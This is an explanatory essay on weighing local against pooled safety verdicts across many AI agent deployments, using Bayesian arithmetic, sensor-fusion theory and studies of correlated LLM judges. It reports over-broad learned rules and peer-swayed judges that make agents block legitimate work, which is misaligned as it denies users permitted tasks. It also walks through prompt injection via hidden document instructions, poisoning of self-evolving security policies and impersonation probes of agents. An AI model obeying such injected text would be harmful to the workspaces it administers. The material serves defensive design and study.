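# Weighing local against shared safety verdicts across many AI deployments

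## Local verdicts, shared verdicts and why they conflict

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, chat and file storage. A vendor may run the same agent for hundreds of customers. Each running instance or installation, with its own users, tasks and records, is a deployment. Before acting on a request, a deployment judges whether the request is harmful. Its local verdict is this judgment, based on what it sees itself. Deployments can also send reports to a pool, which consists of the shared reports and the mechanism that combines them. The pool then sends all deployments a judgment called the shared verdict. The two verdicts sometimes conflict. A deployment that then acts on its local verdict overrides the shared one, and the system's designers must decide in advance when to allow this.

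Such pools are still rare and patchy. The leading AI developers agreed to exchange threat information in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks information sharing second in importance, on the grounds that developers and deployers now mostly learn about attacks separately and share the lessons unevenly.

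Suppose one agent runs in 100 deployments, where it administers team workspaces by creating channels, inviting members and changing permissions. At one site, an attacker uses prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a document that the agent reads. The agent follows the instruction and adds an outside person to a private channel. The deployment discovers this and reports it to a shared pool, which then sends the other 99 deployments the verdict that a request to add an outside person to a private channel is harmful. One of those deployments serves a consultancy whose staff add clients to private project channels every day, so its local verdict is that the same request is harmless.

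Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, staged this attack in a simulated Slack workspace. The target was SED, a defence that writes a security rule after each harmful episode and applies it later. The correct rule would have been to ignore membership changes that arrive through untrusted content, but SED tended to write a broader one that treated membership changes themselves as unsafe. After a single such episode, the agent completed 18 of 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks (26 of 50 in a second batch of runs), compared with 50 of 50 without it. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and the original attack failed in all 60 further attempts. The experiment did not include a pool, since SED protected only one agent. The result applies to the 100 deployments if the pool distributes a rule that broad and the other agents follow it as literally.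 Three of the models that Noor and Jiang screened resisted the hidden instruction, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. In a mixed fleet, though, one susceptible deployment could be enough to spread the rule to all the others.

The consultancy can go wrong in two ways. If its agent turns away a real client, that is a false alarm: calling a harmless case harmful. If it admits an impostor whom a hidden instruction named, that is a miss: calling a harmful case harmless. Measures against one error often increase the other. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, tested a filter that Uber built for its customer-facing agents. Adding a list of forbidden requests to an agent's list of permitted ones cut wrong approvals from 4.7% to 2.0% of the messages that the filter should have blocked. Wrong blocks rose from 3.6% to 8.2% of legitimate messages. (The test also counted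 harmless but off-topic requests as ones to block.)

How suspicious a request should look depends partly on the deployment that receives it. A deployment's base rate is the share of cases of a given kind that are harmful there. At the consultancy, requests to add outsiders are common and almost always genuine. At a firm that never works with outsiders, the same request is odd from the start. Evidence about the particular case, such as who asked and through which document, then raises or lowers the initial suspicion. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the case is harmful than if it is harmless. Two deployments can assign the same likelihood ratio to the same evidence and still be right to reach opposite verdicts, because their base rates differ.

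Hardly any research studies this conflict directly. The usable results come mostly from neighbouring fields such as federated learning, in which many participants jointly train one model while each keeps its own data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. Each phone trains a copy of the current model on its owner's photos or typing and sends only the result to a server. The server averages the results, giving more weight to phones with more data. They warn that no single user's data represents the population, and they mention phones that send corrupted updates but leave them out of scope. A safety pool resembles this arrangement insofar as it averages numbers from many sites. But federated averaging seeks one model that does well on everyone's combined data, while the consultancy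 needs a verdict that is right at its own site.

Another borrowed term is the Byzantine contributor, a participant that may send anything, through malice or fault. Nobody knows which participants are Byzantine. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals around a besieged city who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The traitors stand for computer components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system. Among the 100 deployments, a Byzantine contributor might be one that an intruder controls, or one whose faulty logging marks every request as harmful.

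### One object or one kind of request

Suppose the hidden instruction named a particular account, and twenty deployments have since reported trouble from that account. The consultancy could not have learned this from its own records, and the hundreds of clients it added without incident are little evidence about this account. Pooled evidence about the same account, message, sender or file should therefore usually outweigh local habit.

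OpenClaw, an AI agent platform, treats its add-on "skills" this way. Its marketplace computes a digital fingerprint of each skill's files and looks it up at VirusTotal, a service with a large shared database of threats. For all users, the marketplace then approves benign skills, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily because a clean skill may later become malicious. OpenClaw expects some false positives and concedes that a skill whose harm lies in plain-language instructions will match no virus signature. This type of evidence is precise but narrow, because reports about one file or account don't carry over when an attacker alters the file or opens a new account.

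A report about a kind of request, such as a statement that requests to add outsiders proved harmful in some share of cases, instead sums up many separate events, none of which is the event now before the consultancy. It gives the base rate at other deployments, which is informative only as far as the consultancy resembles them. NIST (2017), the US standards agency, makes a related distinction in its guidance on sharing threat information, between indicators, which are observable traces of an attack, and tactics, techniques and procedures, which describe how an attacker behaves. The parallel is loose, because a description of attackers' behaviour does not show how often honest people do the same thing.

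In the workspace example, the original report concerned one document and one account, but the pool used it as evidence for a shared verdict on a whole kind of request. The pool did not have enough data for this, since the verdict rests on a single harmful event with no count of the harmless ones.

Uber's system avoids some such conflicts by deciding beforehand which rules are shared and which are local. Pal and colleagues keep a central blocklist of common attack patterns, and an entry added once takes effect for every agent. Each agent also has its own record of what its users may ask for. The shared list works well for a known jailbreak phrase, which has no legitimate use anywhere. The scheme has no obvious place for a rule about adding an outsider to a private channel, because doing so was the attack at one site and is ordinary business at another.

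### Four causes of conflict

The local record may be too short. A deployment installed last week that has added three outsiders without trouble has almost no evidence about the risk, so it does best to draw on the pool and rely on it less as its own cases accumulate. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, argues for sharing because no single deployment sees enough attacks to characterise new ones quickly. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the same premise. They trained a detector of unsafe agent behaviour by federated learning, and it succeeded where detectors trained on one operator's data alone failed. The consultancy has thousands of cases on file, but nearly all of them are harmless, so its record may contain as little information about what an attack looks like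 as the new deployment's.

The deployments may also differ in their users, base rates or standards of harm, which is called heterogeneity. When they do, the local verdict should stand over the shared one on questions about a kind of request. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think that such differences are widespread. One author went through all 45 attack tasks in two standard benchmarks for agents and found for each a plausible setting in which an authorised user would ask for the same action. For example, one task adds an outside user to a software project as an owner, which a team might also do when it brings in a new technical lead. This shows that honest versions of the tasks exist, but not how common they are.

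Yu and colleagues tested how well detectors work in unfamiliar settings. A detector trained on synthetic attacks scored 0.51 at ranking unsafe episodes above safe ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Retraining the same design on episodes from the new setting raised the score to 0.70. Sharing was still useful despite differences between settings, since a detector trained jointly across four domains came within 0.03 of one trained on all the data in a single place. These figures are for trained detectors, and the study used benchmarks in place of real operators, so they apply to pooled verdicts only if real deployments differ in similar ways. More evidence cannot resolve differences in standards. If a hospital forbids outsiders in any private channel, its verdict will differ from the consultancy's however much evidence there is, and the two don't need to agree.

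Corrupted reports are a third possibility. An intruder who controls several deployments could report ordinary client invitations as attacks, and so stop the consultancy's work without touching its systems. The same intruder could vouch for a hostile account. The remedy is to limit how much any small group of contributors can change the shared verdict, and to find and exclude the bad ones. Some evidence suggests that corrupted reports are more likely to cause false alarms than missed attacks. Noor and Jiang cite figures for Membrane, a defence that stores paired harmful and harmless examples. With 20% of its memory poisoned, successful attacks rose from 2.1% to 2.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. These figures come from one system's memory, tested on a benchmark of harmful requests, so they are comparable to a pool of shared reports only if poisoned reports enter the pool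 in a similar way.

The attack in the running example fits this category badly. The attacked site accurately reported a real attack, and the attacker never wrote to the pool. The error was generalising that report into an over-broad rule. Excluding the site for false reporting would remove an accurate source and leave the rule in place.

Finally, all the deployments may share an error. If all 100 use the same model to judge harm, 99 matching reports may be no better evidence than one. Noor and Jiang saw SED's judge flag harmless acts, such as adding an internal colleague, when no attacker was present. They did not measure how often this happened, but identical judges would tend to repeat the mistake at every site. Shared records can also spread errors. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a finding that an evaluator's bias in stored records reaches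 later agents that use the same memory, and that no level of contamination is low enough to be safe.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) collects case studies in which researchers probed agents that had email and chat accounts. In one, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, posing as their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, and each took the other's refusal as confirmation. But both had checked the story by asking the chat account that the email described as stolen, so they would have reached the same verdict if the theft had been real.

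If every deployment made the same error, their verdicts would agree and nobody would notice it. A conflict appears when one deployment has information that the rest lack, for instance because the consultancy's project managers confirm each new member by telephone. More reports from the same judge cannot help then, and a rule that discards outliers would discard the one correct answer. Correction has to come from people, a differently built model, or checked cases, meaning cases whose true status a deployment has established for itself.

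### Why the cause is hidden at first

The consultancy's agent sees the same two verdicts in all four situations, "harmless" from its own judgment and "harmful" from the pool. The consequences of choosing either one depend on why the verdicts conflict.

| Actual cause | If the local verdict prevails | If the shared verdict prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Too few local cases | The agent may admit an attacker whom others have already met | The consultancy gains a warning that it could not have produced alone |
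| Real local differences | Client work continues | Staff face false alarms every day |
| Corrupted reports | The forgeries have no effect here | An intruder blocks client work from a distance |
| An error shared by everyone | One site escapes, provided that its verdict rests on outside confirmation | The error reaches the site that could have exposed it |

Lamport and colleagues proved that conflicting messages can leave a loyal participant unable to identify a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives an order to attack from the commander, but a fellow lieutenant reports that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the fellow lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he cannot tell which of them is the traitor. The loyal generals at least share the goal of carrying out a common plan. Deployments may disagree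 even when all their reports are honest, which adds explanations that the generals did not have to consider.

Counting reports can't settle which verdict is right, because sixty reports might describe sixty attacks, come from one intruder with sixty accounts, or repeat one misjudgment by sixty copies of a model. The consultancy's clean history is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the site is safe or that no attacker has tried it yet. Telling these explanations apart requires more than the verdicts themselves, such as where each report came from, whether other consultancies also dissent, and how well the pool has done on checked cases. Most of this information takes time to collect, and the client is waiting to join the channel.

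Doug and Mira also faced this problem when a researcher separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. In a shared channel, Doug then warned Mira that the same person was making the same sequence of requests to both of them. Mira explained that the research context had seemed trustworthy, asked their owner which policy was right, and then adopted Doug's. *Agents of Chaos* counts the exchange as a gain in robustness, and the warning did contain information that neither agent could have had alone. But the two never worked out whether Mira had missed a pattern or had a working relationship with the researcher that Doug lacked.

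## Setting the threshold for each deployment and choosing what to report

Two correct verdicts on the same request can differ widely when base rates differ. For example, a payroll office might run the same agent as the consultancy but rarely let an outsider in. Both receive a request to add the same outside account to a private channel, and both run the same detector on it. The detector flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95. In this example, 1 in 1,000 such requests is harmful at the consultancy and 1 in 20 at the payroll office.

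### From evidence to a decision

Bayes' rule gives the probability of harm after a flag. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that a request is harmful divided by the chance that it is harmless:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

At the consultancy, the odds that a request is harmful start at 1 to 999. A flag from the detector multiplies them by 95, giving 95 to 999, or a probability of 8.7%. At the payroll office, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 95 to 19, or 83%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100,000 requests at the consultancy, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, or 8.7%, are harmful.

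Whether to block then depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability of harm, blocking costs (1 − p) × C_false alarm on average, and allowing costs p × C_miss. Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, blocking is cheaper when

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The payroll office should block the request and the consultancy should allow it.

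Forcing one verdict on both sites would greatly increase losses at one of them. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4, a consultancy that blocks every flagged request loses 1,019 per 100,000 requests, from 999 false alarms and 5 misses. It would lose only 400 if it switched the detector off and allowed everything. The payroll office loses 1,950 if it blocks flagged requests and 20,000 if it allows everything. Two sites can also need different verdicts because a miss does more harm at one than at the other, even if their base rates are the same. The consultancy would be right to block flagged requests too if a miss there were more than about 10.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

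### When harm is rare

The consultancy's position is familiar in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose machines write a million log records a day. If two break-ins a day each leave traces in ten records, 2 records in 100,000 are harmful. A detector that catches every harmful record can still flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless ones if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, reducing detection from 100% to 70% lowers the share of real alarms only from 67% to 58%.

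Axelsson assumed these traffic figures and called the probabilities subjective, but the arithmetic applies wherever harm is rare. Axelsson also warned that making an attack pattern more general to catch more variants increases false alarms. A pool that turns one incident into a broad shared rule has the same effect, and the extra false alarms do the most harm at the sites with the lowest base rates.

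Rates this low occur in AI use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude models over one week. Requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, which is also the rate Axelsson assumed for log records. At that rate, a flag from the example detector would mean a 0.2% chance of harm.

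Instead of blocking or allowing a flagged request immediately, an agent could hold it until somebody confirms it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes similar "waiting-time" policies, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, allowing a flagged request at the consultancy has an average loss of 0.35 (8.7% × 4), so a phone call that settles the matter is the best choice if its loss is smaller than that. At the payroll office, the alternative to calling is blocking, which has an average loss of 0.17, so the call's loss has to be below 0.17.

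### Imagining everyone who might send the message

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of how its models should behave, contains the same reasoning without the formula. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, for example asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most of them are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the facts are easy to find, so Claude can probably tell them what not to mix. Claude should be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making such gases. Since people with many different intentions send the same words, Anthropic regards a response as more like a policy than an individual choice. It adds that this view helps Claude deal with users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

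Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only 1 in 1,000 users, or 1 in a million, could do harm with them. Other tasks are acceptable even if most of the people asking have bad intentions. If the threshold is set by weighing misses against false alarms, declining at 1 in 1,000 is right when a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and declining at 1 in a million is right when it is about a million times as bad. Helping when most of the people asking are malicious makes sense only if a miss is less bad than a false alarm.

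The thousand senders are different people at each deployment. In the constitution's example, Claude should be readier to give out medication information if the operator (the business deploying it) writes that Claude assists intensive-care teams, and more careful if the operator writes that users may be emotionally vulnerable. Without such a description, an agent can only imagine the senders across the whole fleet. Suppose half the fleet resembles the consultancy and half the payroll office, with equal traffic. The average base rate is then 2.55%, and a flag raises it to 71%. An agent relying on that figure would block at every deployment, including the consultancies, where the correct figure after a flag is 8.7%. Imagining the senders gives only a guess at the base rate, so a deployment with good records should use a count instead.

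### Verdicts, probabilities and likelihood ratios

When a deployment shares its verdict, "harmful" or "harmless", it mixes the evidence with its base rate and costs. With a 20% threshold, the payroll office blocks on any evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4.75, while the consultancy blocks only at a ratio of almost 250 or more. "Harmful" from the payroll office may therefore mean very little to the consultancy, and "harmless" from the consultancy shouldn't reassure the payroll office, since the evidence behind it could have a ratio of 200.

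Reporting only verdicts also hides weak signals. Two consultancies might each have a different, independent piece of evidence against the same account, each with a likelihood ratio of 95. Both are right to allow the account's request, and both report "harmless". The pool then has two "harmless" verdicts on an account that, at their base rate, is 90% likely to be harmful on the combined evidence.

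A probability doesn't depend on the sender's costs, but it does depend on the sender's base rate. If the payroll office sends "83%" and the consultancy adopts that number, the consultancy will block a request to which its own calculation assigns a probability of 8.7%. It can correct for this only if it also knows the payroll office's base rate. It can then divide the posterior odds of 5 to 1 by the prior odds of 1 to 19 to recover the likelihood ratio of 95.

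A likelihood ratio leaves out both, and each recipient can apply it to its own odds. Suppose the consultancy's detector has flagged the request, which puts the probability at 8.7%. The payroll office then reports a likelihood ratio of 95 from separate evidence about the same account, such as a suspicious sign-in. This raises the consultancy's odds to 9,025 to 999, a probability of 90%, so the consultancy should block the request. If the payroll office had only run the same detector on the same request, its report would add no new evidence and the probability would stay at 8.7%.

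Likelihood ratios still depend somewhat on the setting. At the consultancy, honest requests to add outsiders look so much like the attack that they may set off the detector 5% of the time instead of 1%, which would lower the ratio from 95 to 19. A useful report therefore includes the detection and false-alarm rates behind the ratio, and the kind of traffic on which the sender measured them. A pool that accepts ratios also needs some limit on them, because a dishonest contributor can report a ratio of a million.

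### Adding up the reports

Engineers faced a version of this problem with networks of radar and sonar sensors whose links could carry only yes-or-no decisions. Chair and Varshney published the best rule for combining such decisions in 1986. Their rule turns each decision back into a likelihood ratio and adds the logarithms. Extended to unequal costs, it declares a case harmful when

log[b / (1 − b)] + (sum over flags of log[D / F]) + (sum over non-flags of log[(1 − D) / (1 − F)]) > log[C_false alarm / C_miss]

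Here b is the base rate, and D and F are the detection and false-alarm rates of the detector that sent each report. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) gives these same weights for a flag and a non-flag. More accurate detectors get more weight. A non-flag also counts as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1/20 for the example detector. The base rate and the costs enter the sum only once, so a pool can send every deployment the same list of reports, and each deployment can finish the calculation with its own base rate and costs.

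| Independent reports on one account | Consultancy (1 in 1,000) | Payroll office (1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 8.7%, allow | 83%, block |
| One flag and one non-flag | 0.5%, allow | 20.2%, block by a hair |
| Two flags | 90%, block | 99.8%, block |

Sending decisions instead of raw measurements reduces accuracy. Thomopoulos and his co-workers calculated the loss for four sensors, each of which detected 95% of signals and had a 5% false-alarm rate. When the centre received only the sensors' decisions and required at least two flags, it detected 99.95% of signals with a 1.4% false-alarm rate. With the raw measurements, it could detect 99.98% with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The difference in false alarms matters a lot at a site where harm is rare. If the consultancy learned only that the four-sensor system had raised an alarm, the probability of harm would be 6.7% if the system used decisions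 and 50% if it used raw measurements.

Much of this loss occurs when the centre reduces four decisions to one. With these sensors, two flags and two non-flags cancel out, leaving the consultancy at its base rate of 0.1%. Three flags raise the probability to 27% and four to 99%. A single shared alarm covers all these cases, so a pool should forward the individual reports, or at least their sum, along with its conclusion. Thomopoulos and colleagues found that a few extra bits expressing each sensor's confidence brought performance close to that of raw data. A deployment that can't calculate an exact ratio could still send a rough grade of how strong its evidence is.

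*Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews the theory behind such systems. When the sensors' observations are independent, it is best to use a likelihood-ratio test at each sensor and at the centre. Finding the best combination of thresholds is practical only for very small networks, because the number of sensible combining rules grows from 168 for four sensors to 7,581 for five. With a pool of 100 deployments, the local detectors will have to stay as they are, and only the combining step can be improved.

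The sensors in this theory only report, so a designer can set their thresholds to suit the centre. Deployments also have to act on their judgments, so they need one threshold for acting and a lower one for reporting. The consultancy should allow the flagged request but still report the flag, so that the pool can combine two weak signals from different sites.

The Chair–Varshney rule needs each detector's D and F, which a pool may not have. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a way to estimate them by counting how often a detector agrees with the combined decision of the others, after sorting those decisions into reliable and unreliable ones. This is risky for a fleet that runs one model, because agreement on a shared mistake would be counted as accuracy. The rule also assumes the detectors err independently, although *Optimal Data Fusion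 of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends it to correlated decisions.

### Averaging probabilities

A simpler pool would average the probabilities that contributors send, using weights that add up to 1. A linear opinion pool averages the probabilities directly, while a logarithmic pool averages the log odds and converts the result back into a probability. With equal weights, the consultancy's 8.7% and the payroll office's 83% become 46% in a linear pool and 41% in a logarithmic one. Neither figure is right for either site, because the two had the same evidence and the pool has averaged their base rates.

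Averaging also fails when contributors have different evidence. If two consultancies each report 8.7% based on independent flags, both pools return 8.7%, but Bayes' rule gives 90%. An average can't exceed its highest input, so it can't reflect the combined strength of independent evidence. Adding the log likelihood ratios to a single base rate, as Chair and Varshney do, avoids this problem.

If the sites pool their base rates first and apply the flag afterwards, the logarithmic pool still gives 41%, but the linear pool gives 71% instead of its earlier 46%, so its result depends on the order of the steps. However, a linear pool limits each contributor's influence. With 100 equal contributors, one can move the result by at most one percentage point, though even that is considerable at a site whose base rate is 0.1%. In a logarithmic pool, a single report of exactly 0% or 100% fixes the result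 regardless of the other reports.

Averaging is reasonable when all contributors have examined the same material for the same site and differ only because their judgments are noisy, as when several AI judges score one message. If some contributors may send extreme values, the linear pool is the safer of the two kinds of average. When reports come from different sites with different evidence, likelihood ratios are better than either kind.

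### Whether AI judges apply a local standard

Everything so far assumes that a deployment can set its own standard. Many detectors are language models that read a written policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe", but they often apply the standard they learned in training instead. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as judges, three of them built for safety evaluation. Annotators had labelled 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese by topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any definition of harm.

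They then changed the definition. One version counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter version counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm. More than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but on average the judges changed about 5%, and accuracy fell by up to 0.15. Giving the judges no definition made almost no difference to their accuracy under the original standard.

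The judges seem to have understood the new definitions. When Alloula and colleagues removed every reference to safety and asked the models to sort requests into categories "A" and "B" by the same criteria, the number of changed verdicts more than doubled. Most judges also did well with an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. The difficulty arose when a new standard contradicted the one they had learned.

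New facts affected the judges more than new standards did. On 194 English requests that used slang or referred to events after July 2025, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. F1 combines precision with the share of unsafe requests caught. Explanations gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual requests, probably because the models already knew the terms. Two to four worked examples barely helped on either set, and examples with swapped labels did little damage. If this holds for pools, a report that describes what an account did should influence a judge more than an instruction to treat the account's requests as harmful.

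The tested models date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may adapt better. The experiment varied definitions of harm but not base rates or costs, so it doesn't show how well judges handle the latter two. It still gives designers a reason to keep the threshold out of the prompt. They can count how often a deployment's judge flags harmful and harmless cases in a checked sample, turn those counts into a likelihood ratio, and apply the deployment's own base rate and costs in ordinary code. Where the local standard differs from the general one, they should test the judge on cases that the two standards classify differently. High accuracy on ordinary cases can't replace this test, because Alloula and her co-authors found no significant correlation between a judge's accuracy and how readily it follows a new definition.

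### Estimating the base rate from few harmful cases

A deployment that has never seen a harmful case still needs a nonzero base rate, because no later evidence can raise odds of zero, whatever the likelihood ratio. As a rough rule, a deployment that checks n randomly chosen requests and finds none harmful can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 clean checks, the consultancy can put its rate below 0.1%. A site with three clean checks can rule out only rates above 63%, so it has to use a figure from elsewhere.

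The base rate estimate only has to be precise enough to make the decision. With the example detector and a 20% threshold, a flag justifies blocking if the base rate is above 1 in 381. About 1,140 clean checks would show with 95% confidence that the consultancy's base rate is below that.

Estimating a site's base rate of attacks requires checking a random sample of requests, because a request that led to no complaint may have been an attack that nobody noticed. The base rate can also be calculated from the share of flagged requests and the detector's known error rates, but a small mistake in the error rates ruins the estimate. If the detector flags 1.1% of harmless requests instead of the assumed 1%, a site with no attacks will appear to have a base rate of about 1 in 1,000. It is safer to check the flagged requests individually, add a random sample of the unflagged ones, and plant test attacks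 to measure how many the detector misses.

Large samples don't remove the problem when harm is very rare. If the 0.002% in Anthropic's election analysis refers to all 250,000 conversations, that is about five conversations. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.0006% to 0.005%.

An old estimate can be worse than a rough one. Suppose attackers discover the consultancy and the true rate of impostors rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. If the consultancy continues to allow flagged requests, its loss is 20,000 per 100,000 requests, compared with 1,950 if it blocked them. If the estimate then stays high after the attackers leave, the consultancy blocks about ten genuine clients for every impostor. Giving recent cases more weight helps, but leaves fewer cases to count. The share of requests flagged is a good warning of a large change, although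 it is a poor measure of a low rate. In this example it would rise from 1.1% to 5.7%.

An attacker can also manipulate the estimate. Suppose the payroll office has checked 20 requests and found one harmful. If an attacker sends about 360 harmless requests of the same kind, the apparent rate falls below 1 in 381, and the office will start to allow requests that its detector flags. Raising the estimate takes far less effort. At a consultancy with one harmful case in 1,000, an attacker could raise the rate to 3 in 1,002 with two clumsy attacks meant to be caught, and the consultancy would then block every flagged client.

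Counting senders instead of requests makes both tricks harder, though an attacker with many accounts can still do them. A deployment can also limit how far its estimate may move in a week without human review, and require confirmation for irreversible actions whatever the base rate. Attackers can also target the people who answer alarms. Axelsson mentions old security lore that the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms.

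## Keeping the reports independent of one another

In the earlier example, a second flag on the same account raised the consultancy's estimate from 8.7% to 90%, but only because the two flags were independent. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for pooling many opinions. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two answers, that each is right with the same probability, above one half, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a panel of three is right 65% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

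All of these assumptions can fail in a pool. If the voters are right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem also assumes one correct answer for everybody, but a question about a kind of request may not have one.

The errors may not be independent either, and the cost of that can be calculated. Suppose each report has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ. The average of n reports then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent reports has variance σ²/m, so the n reports are worth

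m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 deployments count as 4.8. A thousand count as 4.98, and no number of them can exceed 1/ρ, which is 5. The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote.

### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

Deployments that run the same model tend to make the same errors even if they never exchange a message, because whatever misleads one copy tends to mislead the others. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that require a rough numerical estimate. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all copies share, and a random remainder. The remainders were uncorrelated, but the shared part accounted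 for about 91% of the variance, so 30 copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and centred on the truth, it would have fallen by at least 74%. Letting the copies debate made their answers much more alike without reducing the shared error.

Using different models makes their reports only partly independent. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. Even when all nine agreed, they were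 wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped.

Other tasks give similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors tend to be more correlated.

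*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three leading models and cites a typical range for human forecasters. The figure closest to a safety verdict comes from Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, whose six models judged harmless material separately. Applying the formula to these measured correlations shows what 100 reports would be worth:

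| Who judged | Task | Error correlation | 100 reports count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Numerical estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Three leading models | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Different open-weight models | Numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Nine judges from seven families | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Six open-weight models | Safety verdicts on harmless items | 0.33 | 3.0 |
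| Human forecasters | Forecasts | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 to 9 |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for pairs of judges. If two judges wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The same formula applies to false alarms. If two independent detectors each flag 1% of harmless requests, both will flag the same harmless request 1 time in 10,000. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, both will flag it about 40 times in 10,000. If their detections of real attacks are correlated to the same degree, two flags raise the consultancy's probability of harm to 19%, just below its threshold for blocking, instead of 90%. Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, so the correlation between more accurate detectors may differ.

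The formula also shows why a different model is not always a better second opinion. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families instead of the same one, the error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the models' internal states another way, that share rose slightly. A designer choosing a second judge should therefore consider its accuracy as well as its developer.

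Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Depending on the setup, such contradictions exposed between 5% and 78% of the errors two models shared. The rest were consistent mistakes, which this check cannot distinguish from correct answers.

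### When judges see other verdicts first

Correlation of this kind exists before any communication. Hu and Qu studied what happens when judges also see other judges' responses. They used six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and 200 items from each of six safety datasets. Each model judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading a message with scripted responses from six peers. The peers either gave the wrong label or abstained. A panel of the six models flagged an item if at least four of them did.

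| What the models saw | False alarms, average model | False alarms, panel |
|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% |

One harmless item was a request for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when judging alone but unsafe after the peers did.

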